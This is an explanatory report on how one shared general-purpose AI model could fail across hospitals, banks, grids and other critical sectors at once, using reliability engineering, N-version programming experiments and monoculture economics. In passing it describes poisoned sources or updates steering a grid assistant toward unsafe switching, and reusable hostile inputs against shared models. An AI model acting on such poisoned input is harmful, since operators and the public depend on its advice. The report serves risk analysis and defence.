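# Simultaneous failure of a shared general-purpose AI model across critical infrastructure and other high-stakes sectors

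## What it means for one AI model to fail in many sectors at once

A shared AI model fails in many sectors at once when a single fault, in the model or in something it runs on, leaves otherwise unrelated organisations with wrong answers or no answers. Suppose a hospital, a bank and an electricity grid operator each buy an AI assistant. The hospital's assistant summarises patient records for doctors, the bank's summarises the files of customers whose payments look suspicious, and the grid operator's sorts incident reports and suggests what to check first. Three vendors sell the assistants under different names, but all three use the same underlying model. One night the company that runs the model installs a flawed update, after which the model tends to lose the last pages of long documents. By morning, the hospital's assistant has left an allergy out of a patient's summary, the bank's has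 left a warning out of a customer's, and the grid operator's has missed a note about a faulty switch, but none of the three organisations has any reason to contact the others.

The model in this example is a general-purpose AI model, meaning one trained on broad data that can be used for many different tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The EU AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, adds that other firms can build such a model into a variety of systems and applications, which is why products in unrelated sectors can depend on the same model. Here, "provider" means the company that develops the model and serves it to customers, directly or through cloud platforms. EU law also uses "provider" for the vendor of a finished AI product, and calls a vendor that builds a model into its own system a "downstream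 provider".

Critical infrastructure means services whose disruption would seriously harm public safety or the economy, such as power, water, health care, finance, transport and communications. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Australian science agency CSIRO, lists the same six sectors and stresses that, as places to install AI, they share old equipment, complex dependence on one another and little tolerance for interruption.

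A robustness failure occurs when a model gives wrong or unsafe output because of inputs, operating conditions or attacks outside what its developers built and tested it for. In an outage, the model is offline and gives no output. Either can affect many customers at once.

### Common-mode failure, cascade and coincidence

When several critical services fail on the same day, there are three possible explanations, and news coverage tends to run them together.

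In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a component or a weakness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of these events at American commercial reactors. One criterion for inclusion is that two or more components have failed, have degraded, or have a deficiency that would have made them fail if they had been needed. Two backup pumps with the same disabling seal defect meet this criterion even if no one has ever needed the pumps. Similarly, the three assistants in the example shared a weakness before anyone gave them a long document.

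In a cascade, one system fails first and then causes failures in others that depend on it. *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* (Lewis and Petit) gives the example of an electricity substation that supplies a water utility's pumping stations. If the substation fails, the water supply fails too. This research tradition goes back to *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which cited the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 communications satellite and California's power crisis as evidence that failures in one infrastructure spread to others.

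The remaining possibility is coincidence, as when the bank's own database crashes for an unrelated reason on the morning the model goes wrong. The two failures may still make each other worse, because the same technicians have to deal with both.

Cascades and common-mode failures call for different remedies. Engineers limit cascades by loosening the connections between systems and giving each system reserves, such as a generator. A reserve does little against a common-mode failure if it has the same flaw. Both kinds of failure can also happen together. For example, if the grid operator overlooks the faulty switch and the hospital's district loses power, the hospital has to deal with the blackout as well as its own bad summaries.

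Systems that share a flaw won't necessarily fail at the same time. A flaw can have no effect until some input triggers it, so a hospital might run into it in March and a bank in June. Simultaneous failure requires both a shared flaw and something that triggers it everywhere within a short time.

### The layers that can be shared

Organisations may share more than the model. Thapa and colleagues use "AI supply chain" for everything needed to build and run an AI system, including data, labelling, model weights, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. They point out that a compromise in this chain can expose otherwise independent organisations at the same time. Distinguishing five layers is enough to work out who a given fault would affect.

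The deepest source of shared failure is training data. A gap or a false pattern in the data can produce the same mistake in every model trained on it, so the failure would affect customers of competing providers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) cites image-recognition models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which often relied on background cues such as green grass to identify cows. For newer models, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of products that look varied but rely on overlapping data, nearly identical designs and similar training methods. The paper also notes that distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can pass a weakness to a different developer's model.

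A flaw can also lie in a model's trained weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Such a flaw affects every product built on that model, whoever sells it, but not necessarily products built on other models. If the provider has released the weights for download, every downloaded copy also contains the flaw, and the provider cannot recall those copies.

The serving stack is the hardware, compilers, routing and sampling code that run a trained model to produce answers for users. A fault here makes a sound model give bad answers, but only to customers whose requests pass through the faulty part. One hospital could therefore get bad answers while another using the same model gets good ones.

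The product layer above that consists of the standing instructions, reference documents, filters and connections to other software that a vendor adds. A fault in this layer reaches that vendor's customers, and crosses into another sector only if the vendor sells there or if several vendors rely on the same add-on. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses an assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and vendors' notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, or a model update, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator, tired of alarms and short of time, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The case illustrates that faulty output affects a power line only when a person or an automatic process acts on it, a step that discussions of AI failure often omit.

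Finally, a power cut or network fault at a large data centre stops every service hosted there, which can include several unrelated models and software that doesn't use AI.

A buyer who changes vendors to gain independence may still be using the same model, and one who changes models may still rely on the same data centre. Lewis and Petit distinguish first-order dependencies on a direct supplier from second-order dependencies on that supplier's own suppliers. The hospital in the example has a first-order dependency on its vendor and a second-order dependency on the model's provider, with which it may have no contract.

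### Wrong answers and lost service

Loss of service is easy to notice because the screen shows an error and staff complain. The organisation then turns to its fallback, which is another way of doing the task, such as a second model, simpler software, or people who still know how to do it by hand. The harm depends mostly on how long the outage lasts and whether the fallback works.

The model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. A patient summary that omits an allergy looks complete, and staff can discover the omission only by reading the full record, which the hospital bought the assistant to spare them. Silent degradation is a fall in the quality of answers while the service still appears to work. It is even harder to spot when it affects only some requests, because a colleague who tries the same thing gets a good result and the complaint looks like a one-off. The harm grows with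 the number of decisions people make before anyone notices, and some of it continues after the repair because the bad summaries are already in the files.

Even an organisation that catches the error may not learn that others have it too. Usually only the model's provider can see that the same fault is affecting many customers. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues observed that firms adapting a model had no automatic way to report faults to its developers. They suggested that developers who gathered several such reports might recognise a defect in the model itself, where each customer saw only a problem in its own system.

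### What could set it off

At least six kinds of event could trigger failure in several sectors together.

- A provider's change, such as a new version or a faulty repair, can reach every customer within hours or days without any of them doing anything.
- A defect in training data can sit unnoticed in many models until users in different places start asking the kind of question that exposes it.
- A hostile input that works on many models allows an attacker to reuse one piece of text against different products and to choose the moment.
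- An outage at the provider or at a computing site cuts off every product that depends on it within the same few minutes.
- A legal order can oblige a provider to withdraw a model from use even though nothing is technically wrong with it.
- A world event that no model was prepared for, such as a new disease, sends similar unfamiliar questions to every model in the same weeks.

Outages, withdrawals and changes by the provider are the most likely causes of simultaneous failures, because they determine when the failures happen. A data defect needs a separate trigger. A world event such as an epidemic can trigger it, but also affects people who use other providers. This makes the failure harder to investigate later, because an epidemic strains hospitals whether or not their software is giving bad advice.

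### Where the concern comes from

The worry about simultaneous failure predates general-purpose AI models. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven computer security specialists, argued that the dominance of Microsoft's operating systems endangered society at large. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and warned that critical infrastructure could be "disrupted in a single blow". A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance published the paper, but stated that the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

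Geer and colleagues' technical argument does not depend on one's opinion of Microsoft. They held that survival rests on both duplication and diversity. Duplicate machines guard well against random breakdowns but are of little use against an attack that exploits a flaw all of them share. Diversity protects against such attacks, and they compared it to a farmer's practice of growing more than one crop. As evidence, they cited the computer worms Nimda and Slammer, which spread rapidly from machine to machine because nearly every machine had the same weaknesses.

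The comparison between Windows and AI models holds only in part. Windows ran on millions of machines, many of them managed by people with no training in security, and "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" identified these poorly maintained machines as the main concern. The paper held that a society could identify and guard a unique and indispensable target. A model that runs on its provider's own computers is more like that kind of target than like the scattered PCs, and the provider can repair or break it for everyone at once.

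By 2021 researchers had extended the idea from operating systems to algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In the same year Bommasani and colleagues, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model. They noted that nearly all the leading language software of the time was adapted from one of a few such models. Improvements to the original therefore spread widely, but the adapted models also inherited its defects. They compared a bias or a failure of service in a foundation model to a manufacturing fault in a part that many cars or aircraft use.

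They left the extent of this inheritance to further research, and an early test had mixed results. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the term "monoculture" to systems that share only some components, and measured whether such systems tend to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had that effect. Sharing a foundation model did so only in some cases, depending on how developers had adapted it. Systems built on the same model should therefore be tested for shared failures, since these cannot be assumed.

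### What would count as direct evidence

Direct evidence of failure across sectors would have to meet three conditions. First, investigators would have to identify a single cause in enough detail to rule out coincidence. Second, that cause would have to produce wrong output or loss of service in at least two critical sectors, each through its own use of the model. A hospital that loses power because the grid failed would not count, because the failure cascaded from another sector. Third, someone would have to record consequences, such as delayed treatment, blocked payments or lost power.

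Partial evidence is much easier to find. A provider's account of an outage may establish the cause without describing what happened in hospital wards, while a hospital's incident report may document an injury without identifying its cause. Laboratory tests can show that two models make the same mistakes, which is a reason to expect joint failures but not an example of one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of far more extreme outcomes, also requires separate evidence for the first failure, its spread and the collapse of each safeguard.

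Existing legal categories do not quite fit this kind of failure. According to the European Commission, a "serious incident" under the AI Act includes a death, serious harm to health, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The definition refers to the malfunction of an AI system, regardless of whether other systems failed from the same cause. A payment stoppage of a few hours would probably fall outside the infrastructure clause, but it would matter for this report if a hospital had lost the same model during those hours.

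The three pieces of evidence would also tend to be held by different parties, with the provider holding evidence of the cause and its customers' customers holding evidence of the consequences. An outage appears in everyone's logs at the same time, but wrong answers may leave no such trace. A lack of recorded cases is therefore less reassuring for wrong answers than for outages.

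## How shared parts change the odds of joint failure

Recorded cases of joint failure are scarce, so the concern about shared models rests partly on probability theory. Suppose ten sectors each rely on an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week. If the systems are independent, so that one failure does not change the odds of another, the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1 a week. If all ten sectors instead use a single model and fail exactly when it does, the expected number is still 0.1, because there is a 1 percent chance of losing all ten (0.01 × 10).

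If the ten sectors use independent systems, the probability that all ten fail in the same week is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Such a week would occur about once in a hundred million times the present age of the universe. With a shared model, the probability is 1 percent, or roughly one week in every two years. Sharing a model lowers the chance that at least one sector fails in a given week from about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰) to 1 percent, but any failure then affects all ten sectors.

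Even if each sector fails equally often with a shared model as with separate ones, sharing can change the total harm, depending on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. If a sector's failure does the same harm whatever happens elsewhere, shared and separate models do the same harm on average. If the first failure does most of the damage, sharing is better. Sharing is worse when harm grows faster than the number of failures, which often happens in an emergency because help and spare capacity run out. For example, a hospital that loses its software can send ambulances to the next hospital only if that one is still working.

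Suppose that emergency teams can fully make up for any two failures in a week, so only further failures do damage. Ten independent systems then cause an average of about 0.00012 damaging failures a week. The shared model causes an average of 0.08, because it has a 1 percent chance of causing eight more failures than the teams can handle. That is nearly 700 times as much damage from the same average number of failures. This comparison assumes that the shared model is exactly as reliable as the systems it replaces. Whether sharing is worse overall also depends on how reliable the shared model actually is.

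### The common-cause fraction

Most real arrangements lie between full independence and complete sharing. Two hospitals may use the same model but have different vendors, staff and networks, so some of their failures have a common origin and others do not. Reliability engineers describe this with a common-cause fraction, here written c, which is the share of each system's failure probability that comes from causes that disable all the systems at once. (Engineering texts usually write it β.)

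If each system fails with probability p, a shared cause strikes with probability cp, and each system fails for reasons of its own with probability of about (1 − c)p. Two systems therefore fail together with probability of about

cp + ((1 − c)p)².

If each of two systems fails with probability p = 0.01, and a tenth of those failures have a common origin (c = 0.1), the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. If the failures were independent, it would be 0.0001. Joint failure is therefore about 11 times as likely, and nearly all of its probability comes from the failures with a common origin.

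Adding a third system with the same shared weakness barely lowers the chance of joint failure. The chance that all three fail is about 0.0010007, because the term for separate failures is now almost zero while cp has not changed. Adding more systems cannot bring the chance below cp. The table applies the same reasoning to the ten sectors.

| | Independent systems | A tenth of failures from a shared cause | One shared model |
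|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a week | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one sector fails | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average failures beyond the first two | 0.00012 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

When c is 0.1, the sectors have most of the everyday failures they would have with independent systems, and a tenth of the risk of total failure they would have with a shared model.

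Nuclear engineers estimate such fractions from operating records. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used for American reactors. Analysts count the failure events in groups of similar components and calculate the proportion in which one cause disabled two components, three components and so on. In pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.07 percent of failure-to-start events disable both pumps. Each of these events disables two pumps rather than one, so the corresponding value of c is about 0.02.

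The fraction varies with the cause. For the same pumps, it is 1.5 percent for events caused by design or manufacturing faults and 3.5 percent for events caused by environmental conditions such as heat or debris. A single value of c for "AI failures" would hide similar differences. An outage at a provider affects all its customers, while one vendor's badly written instructions affect only that vendor's customers.

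### Why separately built systems still fail together

Buyers might hope to reduce c to zero by choosing systems built by separate teams. Software engineers began pursuing this idea in the 1970s under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 and Swedish railways used a simpler form with two programs. If the programs disagreed, the A310's slat and flap controls disconnected, and the railway signals turned red. Engineers who predicted very high reliability from such designs generally assumed that the versions would fail independently.

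Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this assumption is almost always wrong, even when the teams share nothing. Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Of all the programmers who might have taken the job, some proportion θ(x) would write a program that fails on a given input x. θ is near 0 for an easy input and 1 for an input on which every program would fail.

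Now pick two of these programs at random. On a particular input x each fails with probability θ(x), and because the choice of one has no bearing on the choice of the other, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives E[θ²], where E stands for the average. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

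The probability that both programs fail is E[θ]², the value predicted by independence, plus the variance of the difficulty θ. This variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. It raises the probability of joint failure because when one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

A small variation in difficulty raises the odds of joint failure only slightly. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally common condition. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

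The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few hard cases. Suppose θ is 0.001 on 90 percent of cases and 0.091 on the other 10 percent. The average is 0.01, the same as in the ten-sector example. Two systems fail together with probability 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or about 0.00083, which is about 8 times what it would be if they failed independently. For five systems the ratio is about 6,000, but all five still fail together in only about 6 cases in 10 million, because each system handles about 91 percent of the hard cases correctly.

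The common-cause formula is an extreme version of the same model, in which θ equals 1 on a very small share of cases (0.1 percent in the earlier example) and is low and constant on the rest. With ten or more systems, the risk that all of them fail together comes almost entirely from cases on which nearly every system would fail. Moderately hard cases also greatly multiply the odds of joint failure, but those odds start out so small that these cases add little to the total risk.

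Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects a voting system. They had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a distribution in which no program fails on about 99 percent of inputs and one program in ten fails on the hardest. Under that assumption, five versions that vote fail about 100 times less often than a single version, compared with more than 100,000 times less often if they failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. Adding versions can even do harm, because on inputs that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong answer.

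The result is an average over many possible pairs, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. It also assumes that both programs come from the same population of programmers. If two groups use different methods, with difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, the chance of joint failure is the average of θ₁ × θ₂. This can be lower than the value for independent failures if the cases that are hard for one group are easy for the other. Deliberately using different methods therefore reduces joint failure more than just having the groups work separately, provided the methods change which cases are hard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing can reduce this benefit, since debugging may make each version more reliable but leave the versions less diverse.

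A hospital and a bank do not send their AI systems the same inputs. To apply the probability model to critical sectors, a "case" therefore has to mean the circumstances of a given week, such as a new model version, an attack or an epidemic, and θ has to mean the chance that a sector's AI system fails in such a week. Two sectors with separately built systems then fail together with probability E[θ²]. If they share one AI model and both fail whenever it fails, they fail together with probability E[θ]. In the example with easy and hard cases, moving from separate systems to a shared one raises the chance of a double failure from 0.00083 to 0.01, a factor of 12. The factor would be 100 if the separate systems failed independently.

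### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Around the same time, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same one million random cases. The researchers compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

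Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct answers on more than 99.9 percent of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently, so the gap is about 100 standard deviations. The gap is proportionally far larger for bigger groups, with at least three programs failing together on 704 cases when fewer than one would be expected. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

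The shared mistakes were mostly subtle errors of geometry and arithmetic. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also qualifies. Separating the students by university did not prevent this, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), which later examined the faults in detail, found that some programs failed on the same case because of quite different errors, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, so systems can fail together without containing the same defect.

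The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom exercise. He and several former students objected that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the development process undisciplined. In their own six-version study, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. They concluded that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults in the 1986 experiment.

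In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures coincided more often than expected by chance. They added that the study's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ. The reply is one side's account, but outside evidence supports its main point. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that a NASA team, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

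Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, where the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for three programs that voted. This was about a 17-fold improvement, but it would have been several hundred-fold if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and they left open whether the finding extended to others.

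Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Agents built on models from several companies worked from the original specification and produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with a prediction of about 115. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. Voting helped mainly by removing failures that occurred in only one program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group of three failed more than 419 times.

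These programs all solved one problem, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 percent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, but only about a quarter when they all came from one model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's account of hard cases. Both experiments tested finished programs, not models answering questions inside a hospital or a bank.

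### Why figures for pairs are not enough

Researchers often summarise how alike two models are by their pairwise error correlation, a measure of how strongly their mistakes coincide. Even exact knowledge of every pair in a group does not determine the risk that the whole group fails together, so the average correlation across pairs does not determine it either.

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a grid operator each have a system that fails on half of all days, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that each pair of systems fails together on a quarter of days, as it would if the failures were independent. At least three patterns of failure across the three systems fit these rates.

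- If the three systems are fully independent, they all fail together on one day in eight.
- Suppose instead that there are four equally common kinds of day. On one kind nothing fails, and on each of the others a different pair fails. The three systems never all fail together.
- Suppose that on one of four equally common kinds of day all three systems fail, and on each of the others a different system fails alone. All three now fail together on one day in four.

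An investigator who examined the systems two at a time would find no correlation in any of these cases, even though the probability that all the systems fail together could be 0, 1/8 or 1/4.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this classical result to language models. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of cases in which every model in a group is wrong at once. The paper proves that pairwise correlations alone cannot determine β for three or more models. Finding β requires either measuring it directly or assuming something about how errors overlap in groups of more than two.

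The usual, smooth assumption is that each model's error depends on a difficulty that all the models face and on its own random noise. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses this assumption to show that combining more models does not drive the error to zero. If each model is wrong 1 percent of the time and the correlation between models is 0.5 on the statistical model's underlying scale, even the best way to combine their answers is wrong about once in 2,000 cases.

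Chen argues that the smooth assumption still understates the risk that every model is wrong. Under that assumption, β shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If a common cause sometimes makes every model wrong, β cannot fall below the probability of that cause, just as the chance of joint failure could not fall below cp. The two accounts may give the same predictions for pairs of models but diverge as the group grows. Chen's measurements on 67 language models support the common-cause account, because the whole group failed together more often than the smooth assumption predicted.

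### What the formulas need and what nobody has measured

Joint failures across several sectors should be rare, so waiting to count them is a poor way to estimate their frequency. Software safety has long faced this problem. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent where they must be extremely rare. Analysts have to estimate the frequency of joint failure from quantities they can observe more often, and most of these are missing for AI in critical sectors.

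One such quantity is p, the chance that an AI fault disrupts a given sector in a given period. A provider's outage records show how often a model was unavailable, but they do not give p, because a hospital with a working fallback may carry on through an outage and the records omit wrong answers. The length of the period also affects which failures count as joint. Two failures from the same flaw, three months apart, count as joint in an annual figure but not in a weekly one.

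Nobody has measured the common-cause fraction for AI across critical sectors. That would require records of both ordinary and joint failures, with a cause for each. In the nuclear industry, analysts search operators' event reports and equipment databases to compile the figures that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses, but even there data are becoming scarce. Ma and colleagues list 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, only 69 of which were complete failures of a whole group. The annual number of events fell from about 33 to about 3 over that period.

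Analysts also cannot simply use a fraction estimated for pumps. Ma and colleagues warn that fractions estimated within one reactor unit are probably too high for equipment in different units, where the links between components are usually weaker. Links between organisations in different sectors may be weaker still, except where those organisations depend on the same model. Estimates for digital control systems are still being studied. Where one digital system controls many components, the paper recommends mapping the dependencies explicitly instead of including them in a general fraction. The same approach would suit a model that serves many sectors, but it requires knowing which organisations use the model and for what.

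Because of this gap, estimates of the odds of joint failure vary widely. In the ten-sector example, a c of 0.01 gives a one in 10,000 chance that all ten sectors fail in a given week, while a c of 0.5 gives one in 200. Both are so far above the 10⁻²⁰ calculated by assuming independence that the assumption is useless, but they would justify very different spending on protection.

For systems built on different models, the distribution of θ is unknown, and the most important unknown is how often circumstances arise in which nearly all of them fail. Laboratory tests can estimate this for exam questions and programming problems. A week of work in a hospital or control room differs because staff check some answers, ignore others and have other sources of information.

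Nobody has measured how harm depends on the number of failed sectors, either. The earlier example assumed, without evidence, that emergency teams could cope with two failures, and this assumption produced the 700-fold difference in damage. If the teams could cope with none, the average number of damaging failures would be the same with or without a shared model.

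## Whether sharing one model leaves society worse off

The ten-sector comparison assumed that a shared model fails exactly as often as the systems it replaces, but organisations usually switch because they expect the shared model to be better. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing an algorithm can leave a group worse off overall, even when the algorithm works exactly as intended and would improve the decisions of any one member using it alone.

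### How a better algorithm can lead to worse choices

Their model has two firms, each of which hires one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms cannot see a candidate's true value, so each ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that one vendor offers to both. Both methods make random errors, but the algorithm makes fewer. The two firms' staff err independently, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

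An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. One of three candidates is outstanding, and the other two are ordinary and equally good. A firm's own staff rank the outstanding candidate first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 55 percent of the time, second 26 percent and last 19 percent.

If both firms use their own staff, the outstanding candidate has two separate chances. The firm that hires first picks someone else 50 percent of the time. The other firm then prefers the remaining ordinary candidate 35 percent of the time, because its staff have ranked the outstanding candidate last (20 percent) or second to that rival (15 percent). Both firms miss the outstanding candidate 17.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.35). If both use the algorithm, they miss the outstanding candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that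 person last, which is 19 percent of the time.

The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 41.25% | 39.6% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 44.5% | 40.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival chooses. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 40.5 percent chance instead of the 41.25 percent it would have had if neither had adopted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

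Their theorem rests on two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the person at the top of either list is still better on average than the person ranked second on that list. The firm hiring second therefore benefits from an independent ranking. The second condition is that this firm does better if its rival ranked the candidates less accurately, because the rival then leaves better people behind. Under these conditions, however accurately the firms' staff rank candidates, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would hire better people if neither used it.

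The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the staff. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm does better with its own staff, because their opinion is independent. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually does equally well with the algorithm or its own staff while its rival uses the algorithm. By the condition about rivals, both options leave it worse off than if both firms used their own staff. If the algorithm is slightly better still, both firms adopt it, but the improvement is too small to make up the loss.

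A much better algorithm makes up the loss. In the invented example, sharing is better once the algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate last less than 17.5 percent of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate modest losses for ordinary cases. In one case with three candidates, the firms' total is about 4 percent lower than with human evaluators, and in another with three firms, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They can also construct cases in which the people hired cost more than they are worth. The result also depends on the kind of error, and under one standard ranking model, sharing has no effect.

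The loss occurs in normal operation, without a faulty update, an outage or an attack, and Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that it could persist unnoticed for that reason. The theorem therefore supports concern about monoculture, but it does not show that a hospital and a bank will fail in the same week. The loss arises because two firms are choosing from the same pool, whereas a hospital and a grid operator that use the same AI model are not usually competing for anything it ranks.

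### Why organisations converge anyway

Firms in the example adopt the shared algorithm because it gives each of them better results. Sharing also saves money. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that collecting data, cleaning it and building models is expensive. A vendor can spread that expense over many customers.

Sharing a model brings these private gains but also creates what economists call an externality, a risk to others that no single buyer bears in full. In the ten-sector example, suppose nine sectors share a model while the tenth runs its own, equally reliable system. If emergency teams can make up for any two failures, there are about 0.070 damaging failures a week on average. If the tenth sector joins the others, the average rises by about 14 percent, to 0.080. The tenth sector's own chance of failure is still 1 percent, so its managers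 see no loss of reliability and may pay less. Their sector bears some of the added risk, because help is less likely to reach it in an emergency, but most of the risk falls on the other nine.

### A shared provider as a common exposure and a target

Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026), writing in a personal capacity, examine these costs for finance in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model a population of AI agents, which are systems that not only give answers but also take actions such as making payments. Each agent suffers small losses of its own, and a common shock sometimes hits every agent that uses the shared model.

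They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. In their illustration, a shock costs each agent 1 unit and occurs in 3 percent of periods, while ordinary losses average 0.15. The expected loss is 0.18. With a large number of agents, the ordinary losses average out, so the worst five periods in a hundred include all three with a shock. The average loss in those five is 3/5 + 0.15, or 0.75. Adding more agents cannot bring it lower. In general, the minimum is

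Mp/(1 − τ) + μ,

where M is the size of the shock, p its probability, μ the average ordinary loss and 1 − τ the share of worst cases counted (here 5 percent). The formula holds as long as p is no larger than that share. Without a common shock, the figure falls towards μ as the number of agents grows. This is the financial counterpart of the lower limit cp on the chance of joint failure.

An attacker can make matters worse by choosing where to strike. Nagaraj and Lee compare an attack on one user with an attack on the shared model. The harm from attacking the shared model grows with the number of users while the cost of the attack stays the same, so with enough users the shared model becomes the better target. With their illustrative numbers, an attacker who wants money and fears being caught switches to the shared model at 36 users, and one who mainly wants disruption switches at five. Because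 a more valuable target also attracts more effort, the minimum level of risk rises with the number of users until attacks are frequent enough to account for all the worst periods counted (here, the worst 5 percent).

They add that past incidents are a poor guide to this danger because most attackers are criminals after money, who prefer easier targets, and attackers who want to disrupt the whole system are rare.

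The monograph also models the externality formally. In a network where a compromise can spread from firm to firm, each firm pays to prevent harm it might suffer itself, but not harm it would pass on to others. The best-connected firms therefore fall furthest short of the level of prevention that would be best for everyone. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring each firm to meet that level cut expected harm by 39 percent. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agreements among the firms would not be enough, because in their model each firm's cheapest choice is the same whatever the others do. They conclude that regulators should set minimum levels of prevention and supervise shared providers directly.

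These results depend on strong assumptions. There is a minimum level of risk because the model includes a shock that hits all users, but the theory cannot be used to determine how often such shocks occur. The argument about targets assumes that a provider with a thousand customers is no harder to attack than one with ten. Geer and colleagues' point about guarding a single vital target applies here, because if security spending grows with the customer base, the shared model may never become the better target.

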